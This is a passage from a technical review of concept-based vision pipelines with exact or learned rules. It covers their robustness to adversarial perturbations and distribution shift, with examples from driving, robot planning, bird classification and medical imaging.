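This comparison favours the rules, because the attacker targets at most half of the pipeline's recognisers. In most real systems, all the recognisers receive the same photograph, so a change aimed at one reaches the others too. In a test on stock-market news, the researchers attacked every component by directly lowering its confidence in its top choice. With the largest reduction, the certified share was 58.8% with rules and 38.4% without.

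If an attack makes the gorilla recogniser fail completely, the primate rules can still establish that the animal is a great ape, but they may not distinguish a gorilla from an orangutan or a chimpanzee.

Exact inference also limits the size of the system. *CARE* (2022) approximates it with a neural network, which puts a learned component back into the reasoning step. It reports much higher certified robustness than earlier defences on large image datasets.

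### What the error bound covers

Chen and colleagues proved that the error of a neural probabilistic circuit is at most the sum of its attributes' errors plus twice the error of its circuit. Attributes are groups of concepts, such as colour, and the circuit represents the joint distribution of attributes and answers. If four attributes have an error of 1% each and the circuit has an error of 0.5%, the system's error is at most 5%.

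All these errors are averages over one distribution of images, so errors measured on familiar images guarantee nothing about unfamiliar ones. The circuit's error can also rise when only the mix of attributes changes, because the circuit then has the wrong frequencies for the attributes, even if it still gives the right answer for each combination. This makes the bound looser, although the system's answers may be no worse.

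Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, derive a second bound, on how much an attack can change the answer's probabilities. It is the sum of the largest changes the attack can cause in the individual attributes. Like the first bound, it assumes that the attributes are independent given the image. It does not include the circuit's error because the circuit does not take the image as input and stays the same during the attack.

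This second bound concerns stability, and a stable answer can be wrong. In one experiment, Chen and Zhao made the system so tolerant of misread attributes that it ignored the image. Its answers were perfectly stable, but its accuracy was only 29.9%, with or without an attack.

### Correcting to the nearest valid combination

Chen and Zhao also changed how the system uses the circuit, in a way that resembles an error-correcting code. Suppose a no-entry sign is red and round with a slash, and an attack makes the recogniser report blue instead of red. If no sign has that combination, the ordinary circuit links it only weakly to "no entry". The new method counts it towards the class with the nearest valid combination.

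How many errors it can correct depends on d, the smallest number of attributes in which valid combinations from two different classes differ. The method can correct r errors, where

r = ⌊(d − 1) / 2⌋

If d is 3, a reading with one error is still closer to the right class than to any other. If d is 1 or 2, the method can't correct even one error.

The researchers tested this on sums of five handwritten digits, using only digit combinations that gave d = 5 and therefore r = 2. Under the strongest attack on a single digit, the ordinary circuit's accuracy fell below 40%, while the new method's stayed above 80%. On clean images, both were over 99% accurate. The advantage tended to shrink once the attack targeted more than r digits.

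These tests are much easier to protect than ordinary addition, where every combination of digits is valid and d is 1. The full set of German road signs also has d = 1, so Chen and Zhao used a subset with d = 3.

Even on that subset, the new method did no better than the ordinary circuit. An attack on one attribute also caused errors in the others, because the recogniser had learned to use one attribute as a clue to another. For instance, all diamond-shaped signs in the data were white. The same weakness made NS-VQA confuse cubes with cylinders when their colours changed. Training on attacked images weakened these links and made both versions more robust.

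Chen and Zhao suggest increasing d by adding attributes or repeating existing ones. But if the same recogniser supplies every copy of a repeated attribute, one mistake will appear in all of them.

### Attacks on the concepts themselves

An explicit list of concepts also gives an attacker a new target. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) studied attacks on the concept layer of concept bottleneck models and found standard versions highly vulnerable. Training the models to keep their concepts stable greatly improved robustness and reduced accuracy only slightly. An exact rule without redundancy offers no protection against such attacks, because its output follows from whatever concepts it receives, including altered ones.

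Earlier studies disagreed about whether concept bottlenecks make models more or less robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable but Fragile* that those studies measured different things. Their own experiments used an image generator to make either small continuous changes or changes to named attributes, and compared a concept bottleneck with an ordinary classifier built on the same kind of network. On bird images, the concept bottleneck changed its answer more often at every strength of both kinds of change, but only the difference for changes to five attributes at once remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a simpler set of ten everyday categories, neither model changed its answers much.

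In this experiment, a changed answer isn't always an error, since a bird with five different attributes may belong to another species. Because the concept model's second step was fitted to data, the results don't show how an exact rule would perform. Still, they give no reason to expect that naming the concepts makes a system more robust.

### When the errors coincide

XOR is the extreme case of a rule without redundancy. Every row of digits is valid and changing any one digit changes the answer, so the rule cannot be used to detect a misread digit. The redundancy has to come from reading each digit more than once.

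Suppose three recognisers read every digit and the majority decides. If each misreads 5% of digits independently, the majority misreads 0.7%, and accuracy on seven-digit XOR rises from 74% to 95%. Accuracy is about 91% if about a fifth of each recogniser's errors occur on digits that all three misread, and it stays at 74% if all of them do.

Natural shifts tend to make errors coincide, because blur or fog affects everything in an image. In Chen, Vergari and Zhao's addition test, for example, the untuned VLM's errors were clustered in some images, while others had none. Adding detectors helps little if the same conditions cause errors in all of them, and a weighted vote can then give a wrong answer with high confidence.

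## Driving, robot planning and medical images

Most exact rules tested so far used a few clearly defined concepts. Driving, household robotics and medical diagnosis involve more concepts, some of them ambiguous, and it is hard to be sure a list of them is complete.

### Driving with 21 concepts

Chen and colleagues also tested their VLC pipeline on SDD-OIA, the rendered driving task from rsbench. Each image has labels for 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as a red light or a stop sign, and for whether each of four actions (forward, stop, left and right) is safe. The rules connect concepts to actions (a red light or a stop sign means the car must stop) and actions to one another (a car that must stop may not go forward). An answer counts as correct only if it labels all four actions correctly.

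Before fine-tuning, the VLM never recognised all 21 concepts in an image. After training on the concept labels of 6,820 images, it did so in 37.33% of familiar test images and 31.92% of OOD images. These figures are low partly because one wrong concept makes the whole image count as a failure. If errors were independent and equally common for every concept, the VLM would get 95.4% of individual concepts right on familiar images and 94.7% on OOD images. On that assumption, the shift causes a drop of less than one point per concept, and the main difficulty is getting all 21 right in the same image.

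Because VLC's rules are exact, its task accuracy with this recogniser must be at least 37% on familiar images and 32% on OOD images. VLC was the most accurate system on both sets. The VLM fine-tuned on actions did substantially worse on OOD images than on familiar ones. Prism, where a language model applies the rules, scored 15.64% on familiar images and 17.08% on OOD images, a difference that could be due to chance. Prism used the untuned VLM, so its low scores are weak evidence of how well a language model can apply traffic rules.

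The OOD set differs from the training data in its combinations of actions, some of which the researchers held out of training. The traffic rules stay the same, but the mix of concepts and the frequencies of the answers change. A model trained on actions may have learned which combinations are common in the training data, which would mislead it on the OOD set. Its drop in accuracy could therefore come from a preference for familiar answers as well as from a failure to learn the rules.

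Recognition is probably harder on real roads. On BDD-OIA's real dashcam images, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 to only 61%, even without distribution shift.

### Stacking blocks and tidying a house

A robot has to recognise its surroundings correctly many times in a row. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using a VLM in planning. In direct planning, the VLM receives an image, the goal and a list of possible actions, and chooses what to do. In symbolic planning, the VLM only answers yes-or-no questions about the scene, and a conventional planning program works out the actions. The program has a written model of the task, which lists each action's required conditions and expected effects. These conditions and effects, called predicates, play the role of concepts.

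Before an action that requires the robot to be holding a bowl, the system asks the VLM, "Is the agent holding a bowl?" If the answer is yes, the robot acts, and the system then asks whether each expected effect has occurred. When an answer differs from what the written model predicts, the VLM rechecks the predicates and the program makes a new plan.

The direct planner can also change its plan after every action, which makes the comparison fairer than the one in an earlier study of a system called DKPROMPT. That study found a large advantage for symbolic planning, but Merler and colleagues point out that its direct planner had to follow its first plan to the end.

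The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over five open-weight VLMs and four versions of each method. Each difficulty level had 25 tasks.

| Setting | Difficulty | Direct planning | Symbolic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | Simple | 22% | 67% |
| Stacking blocks | Medium | 6% | 47% |
| Stacking blocks | Hard | 1% | 24% |
| Household tasks | Simple | 58% | 11% |
| Household tasks | Medium | 27% | 1% |
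| Household tasks | Hard | 18% | 3% |

Overall, symbolic planning completed 46% of the block tasks and direct planning 9%. The ranking reversed in the simulated household, where symbolic planning completed 5% of the tasks and direct planning 34%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 showed the same reversal.

The VLMs' accuracy in judging the predicates partly explains this. All the blocks are in view and differ only in colour, and the stronger VLMs were almost always right about whether one block was on another or to its left. In the household, even the strongest VLM was less than 90% accurate on whether something was open, within reach or next to something else. Such predicates are also ambiguous, because what counts as "next to" depends on the viewpoint and on who defined the term.

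A household task can require up to 120 of these judgements. If each is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, all 120 will be right in only 30% of tasks. At 90% accuracy, this would almost never happen. The calculation is too pessimistic, since some errors are harmless and the system can recheck the scene, but it shows why small error rates matter. A wrong "no" can leave the program with no possible plan, and a wrong "yes" makes the robot keep attempting an action that can't work. Reminding the VLM of failed attempts made little difference.

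Direct planning did better in the household, but its advantage did not come from the images. When Merler and colleagues gave one VLM blank images, its success rate on household tasks stayed at 24%, while its success rate on block tasks fell from 16% to 4%. For the household tasks, the model seems to have relied on the written goal, the list of actions, text about objects out of view, and general knowledge of how such tasks go. This is useful in an ordinary house but might fail in one where things are not in their usual state.

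The written model also needs a true or false value for every predicate, including those about objects the robot can't see. The simulator supplied these values, and the direct planner received the same information as text. A real robot would have to get them by exploring or asking someone.

ViPlan's results show that using an exact planner with the same VLMs can greatly improve or greatly worsen performance, depending on how reliably the VLMs recognise the predicates. The paper does not test distribution shift, because no system was trained in one setting and then tested in another.

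### Birds on new backgrounds and with new colours

In Koh and colleagues' test with changed backgrounds, concept models misclassified about half the birds and a standard network misclassified 63%. Later work casts doubt on whether the concept models did better because they recognised the named concepts.

The doubt arises because Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote to reduce noise. A network can therefore score well by recognising the species and reporting its usual attributes, even if the bird's legs are hidden. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels agree with annotators' judgements of the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A recogniser that reported exactly what the annotators saw would score about 82% against the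 species labels. Koh and colleagues' models scored about 93% even on the changed backgrounds, so they were probably inferring many attributes from the bird's overall appearance. Learning concepts may have helped mainly by making the network rely more on the bird and less on the background.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly with 38,400 generated photographs of birds, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to produce an ordinary blue jay when given such a prompt. *SUB* therefore generated two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown, and kept the two processes closely linked in the early steps. A VLM and human checkers then removed pictures in which the change had failed.

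A concept model shown the blue jay with the yellow crown still reported a blue crown, and the rest of its output matched the usual attributes of a blue jay. None of the concept models and VLMs in the study could reliably detect the changed attributes. NS-VQA made the same kind of error on cubes in unfamiliar colours, and an exact rule can't correct it.

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that models with high concept and task accuracy often based their concepts on the wrong parts of the image, so high accuracy on familiar images does not rule out this problem. It is also difficult to make a model use the right parts. When Saralajew and colleagues restricted each concept score to a small patch of the image, the scores for wings and tails often relied on the bird's head.

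A vocabulary can also include concepts that make a pipeline less robust. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) includes a test on Waterbirds, a dataset whose training images mostly show water birds on water. This misleading clue reached the second step through background concepts in the vocabulary. Retraining a linear concept model with only bird concepts raised its performance on the two hardest groups by about 0.13 each, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone writing a rule by hand could leave out the background if they knew it was misleading.

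### Medical images from other sources

End-to-end models can perform much worse on images from another hospital. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), a group of standard networks trained to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays had an AUROC of 0.999 on validation images from their own dataset. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The same networks scored 0.629 on X-ray collections from Shenzhen and Montgomery. After the researchers removed possible duplicates across datasets and retrained the networks, the scores were 0.733 for Shenzhen and 0.678 for Montgomery.

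Few studies test concept-based classifiers in this way, but *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does. Its system turns a photograph of skin into 48 yes-or-no concepts, such as "ulcer" and "crust". It then uses AND and OR rules learned from data, and weighs the rules that apply to decide whether the condition is malignant. Gao, Zhou and colleagues trained the models on one collection, Fitzpatrick17k, and tested them on another, DDI.

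| System | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new collection | F1, familiar | F1, new collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 76.4% | 62.4% | 76.3% | 57.5% |
| Yes-or-no concepts without rules | 73.5% | 63.8% | 73.4% | 57.0% |
| Yes-or-no concepts with learned rules | 76.0% | 73.5% | 75.9% | 63.4% |

The learned rules seem to have helped, because the version without them lost almost ten points of accuracy. But the system with rules still lost 12.5 points of F1. Accuracy and F1 are almost equal on the familiar collection and ten points apart on the new one, which suggests that one diagnosis is much more common in the new collection and that the system does better on it. The comparison doesn't include an end-to-end network, so it can't show whether using concepts helped.

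Average concept accuracy did not reveal the drop. In the ordinary concept bottleneck, it fell by less than one point while diagnosis accuracy fell by 14. Most of the 48 concepts are probably absent from any one photograph, so a model can score over 90% while missing many of the concepts that are present.

*Single Domain Generalization in Diabetic Retinopathy* (Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) compares a concept-based pipeline with end-to-end models. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors grade from photographs of the retina. In the pipeline, a detector finds lesions such as haemorrhages, and a classifier grades the disease from them. The researchers call the classifier symbolic, but it is an ensemble of decision trees fitted to data, not a set of written rules. The table gives average accuracy on datasets that the models did not train on.

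| Training data | Best end-to-end model | Lesions only |
|---|---|---|
| APTOS | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Messidor | 57.0% | 67.1% |
| Messidor-2 | 62.1% | 65.2% |
| EyePACS | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| Any three, tested on the fourth | 65.5% | 63.7% |

The lesion classifier did better in two of the five comparisons and worse in three. Its largest lead was ten points, after training on Messidor. The lesion detector also had the advantage of training on about 500 expert-annotated images. Combining the lesion classifier with an end-to-end network raised average accuracy to 59.9% after training on APTOS. But after training on three datasets, the combination scored 58.4%, lower than either part alone.

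Urooj and colleagues also report that lesion features scored 84.65%, against 78.40% for their end-to-end network, when training and test images both came from APTOS. This in-distribution gain did not carry over to other datasets, where the lesion classifier trained on APTOS did worse than the best end-to-end model.

*Concept-RuleNet* (AAAI 2026) contains no test of this kind, although it describes its data as out-of-distribution. Sinha, Xiong and colleagues use the term for kinds of image that were rare in the VLMs' original training data, such as blood cells and satellite photographs. In their system, a VLM describes some training images, a language model turns the descriptions into rules, and a VLM scores how well a new image fits each rule. The final answer is a weighted average of the rules' result and the VLM's prediction.

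Adding the rules raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy from 10.1% to 19.4% on blood cells and from 36.7% to 48.7% on skin conditions. These tests covered unfamiliar subject matter, but not a shift from one hospital's images to another's. The blood-cell score is still far from useful, since the task has eight classes and guessing would score about 12.5%.

In principle, a doctor could correct a pipeline's concepts by hand. When Koh and colleagues corrected two of ten concepts on familiar knee X-rays, the typical error fell from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a grading scale of 0 to 3. According to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), corrections to out-of-distribution medical images often require specialist knowledge and don't consistently help. One possible reason is that a fitted second step has learned to treat a concept's score as evidence of something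 else, so entering the true value makes its prediction worse. A written rule avoids this particular problem.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

A pipeline may recognise every concept correctly and still lack the information it needs to reach the right answer. Saralajew and colleagues gave classifiers the annotators' own list of attributes for each bird photograph, and the best classifier identified the species only 37.5% of the time. Widely used concept models score over 70% on the same birds, so they must be using something else in the image. The 37.5% is not a strict limit, because each photograph had a single annotator, who could make mistakes, and because yes-or-no labels omit differences of degree. But the listed attributes alone don't seem to be enough to tell 200 species apart.

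A rule has to give the same answer to every image with the same concept list. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed

sum, over all concept lists c, of the largest value of p(c, y) for any answer y

where p(c, y) is the share of images with concept list c and correct answer y.

The retinopathy system shows how this can matter under shift. Urooj and colleagues list the clinical signs of the disease, but their classifier's four lesion types leave out two important ones. These are tiny swellings called microaneurysms, which are the earliest sign, and the growth of new blood vessels, which defines the most severe stage. Suppose that, among eyes with the same combination of the four lesion types, 60% have new vessels and 40% don't. The best rule puts all of them in the most severe stage and is right 60% of the time. At a hospital where the proportions are reversed, the same rule is right only 40%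 of the time.

A specialist would grade each photograph the same way at both hospitals, so this is a covariate shift in the images. But the correct rule for grading from the listed concepts has changed. An incomplete concept list can therefore break the pipeline's assumption that the same rule holds at both hospitals.

Language models can propose more concepts, but some may not be visible in an image. Sinha and colleagues had a language model write rules for basophils, a type of white blood cell, from the name alone. It proposed "presence of allergic response", which a picture of a cell can't show. Descriptions of real training images led to more useful concepts, such as the cell's granules, but these descriptions can still miss anything that those images don't show.

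Rules can also omit exceptions. If a police officer waves cars through a red light, the driving rules still require the car to stop, even if the recogniser identifies all 21 concepts correctly. Somebody would have to add a concept for the officer's signal and a rule that gives it priority.

Each added concept gives the recogniser another chance to make a mistake. If the list for the driving task grew from 21 concepts to 40, a recogniser with the estimated 95.4% accuracy per concept would get every concept right in only 15% of images. New concepts can also make a fitted second step less accurate. When Urooj and colleagues added measurements of the retina's veins to the lesion features, accuracy on APTOS fell from 84.65% to 72.52%.
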